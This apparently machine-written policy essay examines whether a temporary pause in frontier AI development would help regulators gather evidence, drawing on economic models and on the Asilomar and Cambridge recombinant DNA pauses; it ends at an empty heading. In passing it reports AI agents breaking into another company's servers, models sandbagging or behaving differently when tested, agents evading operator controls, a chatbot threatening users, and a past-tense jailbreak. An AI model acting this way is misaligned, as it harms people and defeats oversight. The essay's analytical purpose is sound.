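# Using a temporary pause in frontier AI development to gather information for regulation

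## What a pause for information is meant to do

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build most of these models, and since 2023 various people have proposed that these companies pause. A pause is a temporary halt to a stated activity, with an end date or a condition for ending it. Some supporters want to give safety research time to catch up with the models, and others want to give society time to prepare. Another argument is that regulators could use the pause to find out what the systems can do and what harm they cause, and would then regulate better.

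*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that policymakers cannot work out what regulation should aim at if they cannot see how companies design a technology or how people use it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, describes the result as an "evidence dilemma" in which officials who act early may write useless or harmful rules, while waiting for good evidence leaves the public exposed in the meantime. A pause appears to avoid this dilemma, because the risky activity stops while officials gather evidence. Mark Rodseth of the technology firm CI&T, quoted in ITPro's *What would pausing AI development actually achieve?*, spoke in 2023 of a "breathing space" for writing policy, though he thought six months was far too short to matter.

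In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because that year's models were too weak to teach much about the dangers of strong ones. He thinks current models are worth studying, and he wants developers to slow down, though not to halt. But he would use most of the extra time for research inside the companies, and a developer can spend six weeks repairing its own safeguards without officials learning anything from the work.

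### The chain of four steps

A pause for information is meant to work in four steps. An activity stops, and a public authority then gains access to something it could not examine before. The authority learns something from that access, and a rule changes because of what it learned. Any of these steps can fail even if the others succeed.

A pause may not stop frontier AI development. *Pause For Thought*, an essay about a 2023 debate on pausing AI, reports a common objection that developers would give up nothing in a six-month halt, because they would probably need longer than that to prepare their next big training run. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes a mandated pause as a stopgap but acknowledges that companies might stockpile data for later training.

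A pause may not give regulators access to the information either. Outsiders can't easily tell a stopped training run from a running one. For models that a company uses only internally, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which a regulator has no power to demand facts about a system's training compute, capabilities and uses until it shows that the law covers the system, but needs those facts to show it.

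Investigators who gain access to an AI company may still learn less than they hoped. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes how two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days inside OpenAI after its agents broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. A regulator with the same six days would probably have faced the same limits.

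Finally, gathering information may not lead to regulation. Mother Jones' *The threat of human extinction will get Congress to act on AI* (2026) reports that alarm about AI had been spreading among policymakers all summer, but by August 2026 neither of two prominent bills that would let US officials order a shutdown had reached a committee vote.

If, for illustration, each step has a 70 per cent chance of working once the previous step has worked, the whole chain works about one time in four.

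### Kinds of pause

A training pause stops a company from building a new model or from carrying out one stage of the work. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a mass of data) for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 but continued smaller internal research, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). A deployment pause stops a company from offering a finished model to users or using it internally. Anthropic is also trying a narrow deployment pause. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making the next generation more capable.

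During a deployment pause, testers can examine the finished model. During a training pause there is no new model, so officials can study only earlier models and the company's plans. However, a deployment pause cuts off evidence about what happens when people use the system.

Halts also differ in who decides. In a voluntary halt, the company chooses when to stop, what to show and when to resume. In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that companies were endorsing a slower pace without naming any model they would delay. Anthropic had announced such a delay by 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The delay met TechRadar's complaint, but not the objection in Ramos's *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong* that companies selling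 a product should not be the only ones judging its risks.

A negotiated halt rests on an agreement between companies or between a company and an authority. Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers share new models with a US standards body 30 days before launch and coordinate a slowdown if major risks turn up. An ordered halt comes from an authority with legal power over the company. Data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law, have stopped chatbots in this way, and the US suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June 2026 was also an ordered halt. An authority that orders a halt can require the company to answer its questions before restarting, which gives it leverage it lacks when the company stops voluntarily.

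The 2023 open letter that made the idea famous asked for a fixed pause of six months. *Coordinated Pausing* instead proposes that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model failed, its developer and the other developers would pause related work, and they would resume only after analysing the danger and putting precautions in place. Jonas Schuett, who co-wrote the paper, told Marketplace in *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that the length of such a pause "wouldn't be arbitrary". Under this scheme, some of the learning comes before the pause and is the reason for it, rather than resulting from it.

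A pause for information is meant to be temporary, unlike an indefinite ban. The people in the 2023 debate who favoured a total stop did not expect regulators to learn enough to make continuing safe, and some feared that an AI system could deceive the regulator. Matthew Barnett, another participant, pointed out that some supposedly temporary moratoria have become permanent, such as the one on above-ground nuclear tests. A moratorium on regulation is nearly the opposite of a pause, because it halts rule-making while developers carry on. In a passage that thezvi quotes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei recalls fighting a 2025 attempt to keep US states from regulating AI with no federal law to replace state rules.

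### What regulators lack

Officials lack reliable knowledge of what AI systems can do. Leading developers run internal systems stronger than any they sell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that even access to a model does not establish its capabilities, because models in experiments have sometimes performed worse under evaluation than in other settings.

They also do not know how well safeguards hold. Researchers have got past safety training just by putting harmful requests in the past tense. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed CAISSI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. The models usually answered even when they recognised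 that a question might serve a harmful purpose.

Company practice is even harder to see from outside. A model that customers never use can still do damage if the company monitors it badly, which is why *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors examine whole organisations as well as models.

Harm in use is another concern. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which language models that researchers had tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so tests before release could easily have missed the problem.

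### Ways of finding out

An information request is a regulator's demand for documents or answers. It is binding where the law lets the regulator compel a response, and it works best when the regulator already knows what to ask for.

In testing with model access, officials or their contractors run the model themselves. CAISI signed agreements for such testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The agreements cover tests before and after release, and developers may hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed, as Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) explains.

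Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company's systems and staff. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations that would get this kind of access, including to source code, training data and conversations with researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. thezvi doubts that developers are granting all the access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect. A regulator also doesn't automatically learn what the evaluators find. Charnock and colleagues propose that serious concerns go to a government body when other mechanisms have failed.

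Officials can learn what has gone wrong from incident reports, and California already requires frontier developers to alert the state to critical safety issues. These reports contain little about normal operations, so officials have no baseline for spotting trouble early. In interviews and hearings, officials can question staff, executives and critics directly and bring out disagreements that a company's documents leave out. Governments can also commission experts to gather and weigh the evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is one such study, and California passed its frontier AI law later the same year.

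Most of these methods do not require a pause. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) lists voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection as ways to give regulators visibility into the industry, and a company can keep working under all four. Embedded evaluation may even go better without a pause, because it is hard to judge whether a company's monitors catch misbehaving agents when no agents are running. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

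Pre-deployment testing is the harder case. It needs an interval between the end of training and release, and that interval is a pause only if the company would otherwise have released sooner. A halt also keeps the company's systems from changing while they are being studied. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. So the case for stopping seems strongest where a new model could do serious or irreversible harm before testers finish, or where a company will not answer questions until it has something to lose. Stopping is mostly counterproductive for gathering evidence of harm in ordinary use.

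### From finding to rule

The quickest route is for an authority to tell one developer what it must change before it may resume development. The authority can do this in weeks, but the requirement applies only to that developer.

Official guidance reaches the whole industry but isn't legally binding. In October 2026, three US agencies issued ten voluntary practices for handling cases in which AI agents act without instruction and get around their operators' controls. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* traces the practices to established cybersecurity frameworks, CAISSI's experience of testing models, and a workshop held in May. The agencies issued the guidance about five months after the workshop, and none of these sources required a pause in AI development.

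Regulations are binding rules that an agency writes under powers a legislature has already given it. The legislature can create new powers by passing a statute, but major statutes usually take years, while the best models improve from month to month. A six-month pause could therefore end well before the legislature passes the statute it was supposed to inform.

A finding can also stall inside government. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether a test result or politics shaped a rule.

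### Five questions for every case

Five questions show how far along the chain a real halt got:

1. Who halted what, and was the halt voluntary, negotiated or ordered?
2. What could the authority see during the halt that it could not see before?
3. What did it find?
4. Which rule followed, and how long did that take?
5. Could the authority have learned the same thing without a halt?

Whether the halt was necessary is the hardest of these questions to answer, because nobody can rerun the same case without it. The halt may have been unnecessary if the authority already had the power to demand the documents it received during the halt, or if an outside evaluator found the same weakness at a company that kept working. But if the company had ignored earlier requests and replied only once its product was off the market, the halt helped the authority get the documents, even though they had all existed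 beforehand.

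## When waiting teaches more than releasing

Long before anyone proposed pausing AI, economists had a theory of waiting for information. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied decisions such as whether to build on unspoilt land. Building permanently destroys the unspoilt land, but leaving it alone keeps both choices open. If people will know more in ten years about what the land is worth, leaving it alone has extra value now, called option value, because they can still act on what they learn. This value disappears if nobody will learn anything in the meantime, or if the builder could undo the work at no cost.

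For an AI model, releasing takes the place of building, and some releases are much easier to reverse than others. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download. Habits are hard to reverse too. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, suggest that schools might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

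David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why officials tend to learn about a technology's harms late. While a technology is young, they could easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing transformative AI, points out that earlier transformative technologies took decades to go from breakthrough to wide use, giving governments more time than they have with AI. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, mentions nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of designs and safer or more efficient ones were passed over.

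Collingridge's dilemma is a problem for the case for waiting. A pause keeps frontier AI easy to change, but if the harms appear only once people use it, officials may end the pause knowing little more than when they began.

### Two models of learning about harm

Acemoglu and Lensman model an economy whose sectors can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology might cause a disaster. If it does, every sector that has switched suffers damage, and some can't switch back. Each year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, so the best plan is to let the sectors with the least potential for harm switch first and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster. Private companies would move too early, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest, as one remedy, barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors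 until a set date.

In the paper's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, a disaster that is coming arrives after 20 years on average, and a sector that switches to the new technology has an even chance of getting stuck with it. Switching all sectors then takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 years if the technology improves faster, because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

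Waiting teaches little during a short pause, though. Under the paper's formula, the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20 per cent to about 8 after 20 years without one, but only to 19.6 after six months. A six-month halt would teach officials something useful only if they used it to run tests that produced information much faster than waiting does.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, traced the case for delay to one assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, that people learn at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, in which the chance that a real harm comes to light equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology. Suppose people are learning by doing and put the chance of harm at 20 per cent. If half the economy adopts the technology and nothing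 goes wrong, their estimate falls to about 11 per cent. If nobody adopts it, the estimate stays at 20 per cent however long they wait.

Suppose that in each of two periods a technology brings a benefit of 1 and, if it is harmful, damage of 3, and that the second period counts for nine-tenths as much as the first. A planner who can learn nothing should adopt it only if the chance of harm is below one in three. In Gans's model, a planner who can undo the adoption should accept a chance of up to about 49 per cent, taking an expected loss in the first period to learn whether the technology is harmful. If adoption is permanent, the planner should be more cautious. At a 25 per cent chance of harm, the best plan is then to adopt the technology in about 78 per cent of the economy and expand only if no harm appears.

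The table gives Gans's general results. Each entry compares early adoption with what the same planner would choose if learning were impossible. An optimistic planner is one who would adopt the technology without further evidence.

| How people learn | Adoption can be undone | Adoption cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, sometimes faster if pessimistic |
| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

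So learning is a reason for delay only when adoption is hard to undo and the planner would otherwise have gone ahead. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning doesn't depend on adoption, "mostly for simplicity", but also argue that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They name learning from early adoption as a subject for future work. Whether learning depends on adoption is a factual question, and I expect the answer to differ between harms.

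Both papers are about adoption, so they apply more to deployment pauses than to training pauses. They also leave out rivals who continue during a pause, a problem economists study with race models.

### One release decision in numbers

Suppose a new model is worth 100 to society if it is safe and −300 if it is dangerous, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous. Releasing it now has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

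A pause delays people's access to the model even if it is safe, so let the value of a safe model fall to 95. (How much people lose during a halt is uncertain, though Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT offers a natural experiment.) Let d be the probability that the pause exposes the danger if the model is dangerous. If it does, nobody releases the model and the outcome is worth 0. The pause is then worth 0.8 × 95 − 0.2 × 300 × (1 − d), or 76 − 60(1 − d).

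If d is 0, the pause is worth 16, which is 4 less than immediate release. The pause beats immediate release once d exceeds about 0.07. Even a poor test justifies the pause here, because the delay loses 4 and a perfect test would save 60.

The 20 per cent figure is invented. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, because there are no past data to check the estimate against. But the calculation doesn't require an exact probability. If testers would catch half of all dangerous models, pausing is the better choice whenever the chance of danger is above about 3 per cent. Someone who can't name a probability may still be willing to say whether it is above or below that threshold.

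The example has no false alarms, which favors the pause. If officials also blocked a third of safe models by mistake, a pause with d = 0.5 would be worth about 21, hardly better than releasing at once.

Now suppose the company can withdraw the model at the first sign of trouble, which limits the harm from a dangerous model to 30. Immediate release is worth 80 − 6 = 74. A pause with d = 0.5, followed by release if the testers find nothing, is worth 76 − 3 = 73. Pausing is now the worse choice, although the probability of danger and the quality of the tests haven't changed. It would be better only if d exceeded two-thirds. A regulator might therefore gain more from ensuring that a company can withdraw a model quickly than from a few more weeks of testing. Withdrawal doesn't work if the model's weights can be downloaded, or if the harm is complete before anyone notices it.

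Governments can also make companies pay for harm after it happens. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans finds that liability works better than advance restrictions in many of the scenarios he models, depending on how large the harm could be relative to the benefits. But a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth, so the case for pausing first is stronger for the worst harms.

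### Learning by using and by waiting

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model. A company decides how far to scale up a technology, in development or deployment, and can't scale it back down. It learns as it scales and as time passes. Some things can be learned only through both, such as a side effect that appears only after several years of wide use. The company is more willing to take risks than society is, because it captures more of the gains or suffers less of the harm.

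The rule they favour is an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on how far the technology can grow in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. They prove that no other kind of rule in their model does better in the worst case, whatever the company privately knows. Roughly, if a company that likes risk chooses to go slower than the cap, its caution is good for society too, so the regulator only has to stop it going too fast. Of the rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through.

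In these terms, a pause is a speed limit of zero. The technology stays at its present scale, and people learn only by waiting. That could be the right limit for a while, but unlike an adaptive limit, a fixed six-month pause would not change as soon as the evidence did. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal. They leave open where the limits should be and how anyone would enforce them.

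Their cap also depends on what the regulator can see, which may be much less than the company sees. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same economists, notes that laboratories often know most about a technology's harms but have little reason to tell a regulator who might slow them down. It proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experiments, so that the regulator doesn't have to rely on the company's word. Officials who ask a company for its views during a pause would have the same problem unless they could check the answers.

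Waiting can be useful even if nobody learns anything about the risk. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a technology that may become safe over time, as researchers find fixes and governments build institutions. They assume that harms are harder to mitigate once the technology is large. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) addresses the related problem of how to pace AI when the productivity of safety work is uncertain.

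### What tests can show

The size of d depends on what officials want to learn. Testers can find out whether a finished model gives usable help with a chemical weapon, or whether its safeguards hold up under a week of attacks, before any customer uses it. Extra time before release helps directly with questions like these. Gans thinks lab learning works well when what is being tested behaves the same way outside the lab, as with drugs and building standards.

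He is more doubtful where people react to the technology. A chatbot in schools makes assessment harder and may put pupils off working, but over several years it may also give them a kind of personal tuition. A short trial could show the damage but miss the benefit, and so keep a harmless product off the market. A social media algorithm might instead seem harmless at first and change behaviour widely later. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, lists misinformation and the replacement of workers among the harms that are hard to assess without real use.

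A limited trial falls between a laboratory test and a full release. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans argues for small experiments instead of a pause, so that harms appear while they can still be contained. In his model, a trial covering 5 per cent of the economy has only a 5 per cent chance of exposing a harm. That figure seems too low for a trial in which researchers know what they are measuring and have a comparison group, but such a trial may well miss rare harms.

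Tests can also fail on the questions they ought to answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies a gap between tests and real use. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, explains that this gap can arise because test scores are inflated or because test conditions differ from real ones. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

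A longer pause therefore doesn't always raise d. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, another six weeks of the same tests will show more good behaviour and may increase misplaced confidence. Officials would need other evidence, such as records of what the model did when staff used it for ordinary work. A deployment pause that also stopped internal use would prevent new records from being made.

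Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of social bias. Developers can fairly easily train a language model not to say harmful things about a group of people, but the model may still describe that group in subtly biased ways. The paper also cites a review which found that many supposed tests of harmlessness mostly measured a model's general capability.

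Evidence from use has its own weaknesses. Gans (and, separately, Acemoglu and Lensman) treats a period without accidents as good news. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle *Challenger* had made nine successful launches before the 1986 disaster, and that this record led engineers to neglect safety warnings. A year without accidents from today's AI models is even weaker evidence that next year's models will be safe, because they may be able to do things that today's can't.

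Regulators may also not see what happens after a release. In Gans's model the planner finds out when a harm comes to light, but in practice the company may keep the useful details to itself. In 2023 users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat, a search assistant, sometimes threatened them. Microsoft patched the problem but, as Casper and colleagues complain, never published a report on the decisions that had led to it, so only the company could know why it had happened. Releasing a model early to learn from it makes little sense as public policy unless the company has to report what it learns.

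### How much evidence a rule needs

Even when officials have learned something, they have to decide whether it justifies a rule, and people disagree about which of the evidence dilemma's two errors to fear more. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI safety, he said that risk management had to be based on science and fact. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, called for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them heavily. It also called for governments and researchers to produce more evidence, for example through testing, incident reports and monitoring.

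Casper and colleagues think a high standard can make the evidence harder to get. Companies do much of the research on AI and choose what to publish. Lawyers commonly advise businesses against writing down the dangers of their products, because the documents could turn up in court. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies spent years calling for more research while their products did harm. Casper and colleagues also criticise the 2024 article for not disclosing that five of its authors had ties to industry. Its authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations.

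They answer by separating substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it, for instance by making them register models or report incidents. They argue that ignorance can be a decent reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to pass a process rule straight away. They list 15 process rules and similar measures that would produce evidence, and in February 2025 they credited the UK with only one of them, its AI institute. They accept that the paperwork would be a burden, but think a ban would be a much heavier one.

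I think the two camps are closer on this than the argument suggests. Casper and colleagues mainly object that the 2024 article's proposals are too vague about what regulators should do. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also recommends policies that generate evidence. It defines evidence broadly, including careful analysis as well as the kind of trial that medicine relies on, because the science of testing AI is immature.

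A pause is meant to produce evidence, like a process rule, but it stops developers from doing something, like a substantive one. Someone could accept everything Casper and colleagues say about reporting and still think that officials know too little to order a halt. Reporting rules would also make a later pause more useful. If a company has avoided writing down what worries its engineers, officials will find few documents to read during a halt.

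Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, doubts that either side can wait for mature evidence. Some people want AI development to stop until risk management can strongly assure safety, and others want regulation to wait until risk management is mature. He thinks reaching that maturity could take decades. For a danger such as AI help with biological weapons, there may be no solid answers until a model can clearly provide that help, and by then the risk may already be serious. A pause before that point would come too early, as Amodei said of the 2023 proposal.

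Karnofsky suggests developing risk management practices the way technology companies develop products, by putting out a rough version early, looking for faults and revising it. Google DeepMind did something like this in 2024 when it published a safety framework that it called exploratory and expected to change. He wants critics to look less at whether such documents are rigorous and more at whether companies revise them often and settle the questions they left open.

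Under this approach, officials could end a pause with a provisional rule based on what they had learned in a few weeks, and set a date for revising it. But a revision can weaken a rule as well as improve it, and a company that writes its own safety framework can loosen that framework when it becomes inconvenient.

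## Two research pauses in biology: recombinant DNA and gain-of-function

Biologists and their funders have paused research several times to work out rules for it. In 1974 scientists put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. In 2014 the US government stopped paying for experiments that might make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. Advocates of an AI pause have since cited both as precedents. Rules followed each pause, but much of the evidence about the DNA experiments arrived years after that pause had ended. When the pause on virus research ended, some of the most important numbers were still missing.

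### The Berg letter and the Asilomar meeting

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA with enzymes, join pieces from different species into what they called recombinant DNA, and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and some of them worried that a laboratory strain carrying new genes might escape and spread.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The letter also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set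 up a committee to test the hazards and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the next year. Berg's group admitted that it was acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile work.

Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody had the power to enforce it. Scientists probably complied because few groups had mastered the technique, and because the letter's signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had done much to develop it.

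About 150 scientists and some lawyers met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide whether to end the halt. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of containment.

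| Level | Example of an experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Copying DNA from cold-blooded animals | Restricted access, no sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth |
| Moderate | Copying DNA from animal viruses or warm-blooded animals | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in the room, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
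| High | Some work with disease-causing organisms | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air |

A few experiments stayed off limits, including copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, copying genes for toxins, and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

The seven-month pause had produced hardly any measurements of the danger. Berg and colleagues expected the first estimates of risk to be "difficult and intuitive". They knew little about how long laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and nothing about whether bacteria carrying animal DNA could infect higher organisms. They also noted that the molecular biologists who made recombinant DNA didn't usually do the kind of experiments that could answer these questions, so the work would need other specialists.

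The Asilomar meeting produced one very practical idea: breeding weakened bacteria that could not multiply outside the laboratory. Mostly, though, the scientists agreed on how to proceed while they still didn't know the risks. The halt probably helped them agree, since those who wanted to get back to work had a strong reason to attend and reach a decision.

### The NIH guidelines and the evidence that came later

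NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the Berg letter. They graded laboratories from P1, where ordinary good practice was enough, to P4, a sealed facility built for the most dangerous germs. They also graded the bacteria, and for the middle grade, EK2, a scientist had to show that no more than about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, needed more than a year after Asilomar to breed a strain that passed.

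The guidelines applied to researchers who took NIH money. A private company could ignore them, although most companies said they would comply.

Better evidence came in June 1977, when NIH brought specialists in gut infections to a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts. They reviewed studies of K-12, the strain of *E. coli* that most laboratories used. After decades in laboratories, K-12 had lost much of its ability to settle in the gut. Researchers had tried to make it dangerous by giving it genes that make other bacteria harmful, and had failed. Sherwood Gorbach, who chaired the workshop, told NIH that the participants agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into an epidemic germ. Some of them complained that his summary played down the risk that K-12 might pass its new genes to hardier bacteria.

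Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, two NIH scientists, then tested the danger directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in rodents, into K-12 and gave the bacteria to mice. Mice catch polyoma from tiny doses, so the experiment would have detected even a weak infection. The mice that received live bacteria stayed healthy. Some forms of the cloned DNA did infect mice when the team injected them, though far less readily than the virus itself, and critics emphasized this result. The group published its results in 1979, nearly five years after the Berg letter.

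This was the second kind of experiment that the Berg letter had asked scientists to put off, so while the halt lasted, nobody who respected it could run the test that would have shown whether it was necessary. The NIH guidelines later required a P4 laboratory, and the team had to wait until one was ready. By contrast, most of the Falmouth evidence concerned ordinary K-12, so NIH could have commissioned the same studies in 1974 whether or not other scientists were halting their work.

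NIH relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in January 1980, after which most experiments with K-12 needed only the lowest level of containment. The scientists at Asilomar had intended to start with strict standards and loosen them if the risks turned out to be smaller than they feared. Karnofsky recommends a similar rough-draft-and-revise approach for AI. The guidelines lasted for decades in revised form. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August, proposes to replace them with a policy that covers all biohazards and cuts paperwork for low-risk research.

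In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA, several of which would have bound private companies as well as universities. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created a national commission to regulate the field. Scientists lobbied hard against it, using the Falmouth conclusions to argue that the danger had been exaggerated. Kennedy withdrew his support that autumn, and none of the bills became law. The new evidence thus weakened existing rules and helped prevent new legislation. A pause in AI development could have a similar effect, even if its supporters expect it to lead to stricter regulation.

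### The moratorium in Cambridge, Massachusetts

NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976. On the same day, the city council of Cambridge, home to Harvard and MIT, held a hearing on whether to allow the research at all. Professors from both universities testified. Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, had learned of the plan from a newspaper. He wanted a two-year moratorium, according to *From Controversy to Cure*.

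After a second packed hearing on 7 July, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the moratorium covered only experiments that NIH assigned to P3 or P4 laboratories, so scientists could continue less risky work. The council later extended it by three months.

The council also created the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board to advise it. Many people wanted a board of supporters, opponents and a few neutral residents. In an August 1976 letter, the city manager told the council that he had rejected this idea because it would set the two camps against each other. He chose nine residents who did not work in the field, including a nurse and a nun. They spent the autumn questioning scientists from both sides.

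In December the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra conditions. On 7 February 1977 Cambridge City Council unanimously passed an ordinance based on this advice. It required laboratories to write a manual of their procedures, submit it to a new city biohazards committee and train all their staff in safety. It also banned P4 work in the city. The council adopted most of the other proposed amendments as well, according to Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research*. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Is Here to Stay* noted that even Vellucci voted for the ordinance.

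The process took seven months, much faster than NIH managed. But Cambridge governed only a handful of laboratories, and it could copy the technical parts of its ordinance from guidelines that NIH had just finished.

The board worked out what precautions a group of ordinary residents would accept after months of listening to experts, which the scientists at Asilomar could not have decided for them. It discovered nothing new about the biology, and it could have heard witnesses and read the NIH guidelines without a moratorium. Harvard's laboratory was still only a plan, and the moratorium was useful mainly because it kept the disputed work from starting before the board reported. With a council split 5–4 and a mayor who wanted a two-year ban, it may also have been the mildest measure that could have passed.

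One strength of the ordinance was that, unlike the NIH guidelines, it applied to private companies. In November 1980 the council revived the review board to study the use of recombinant DNA in manufacturing (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). When the council extended its rules the following spring, councillor Sandra Graham argued that the city could not trust private industry to regulate itself. Vellucci also worried about red ants and fruit flies, according to the Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*.

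Cambridge still has a biosafety committee. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) takes its scientific definitions from outside guidelines. Amendments to those guidelines count as approved if the health commissioner does nothing for sixty days, so the law stays up to date without a council vote each time. Cambridge Day credits the 1976 debate for the biotech boom in the city's Kendall Square. Clear rules may well have reassured investors, but companies also had Harvard and MIT nearby, so it is hard to know how much the ordinance mattered.

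### The pause on gain-of-function research

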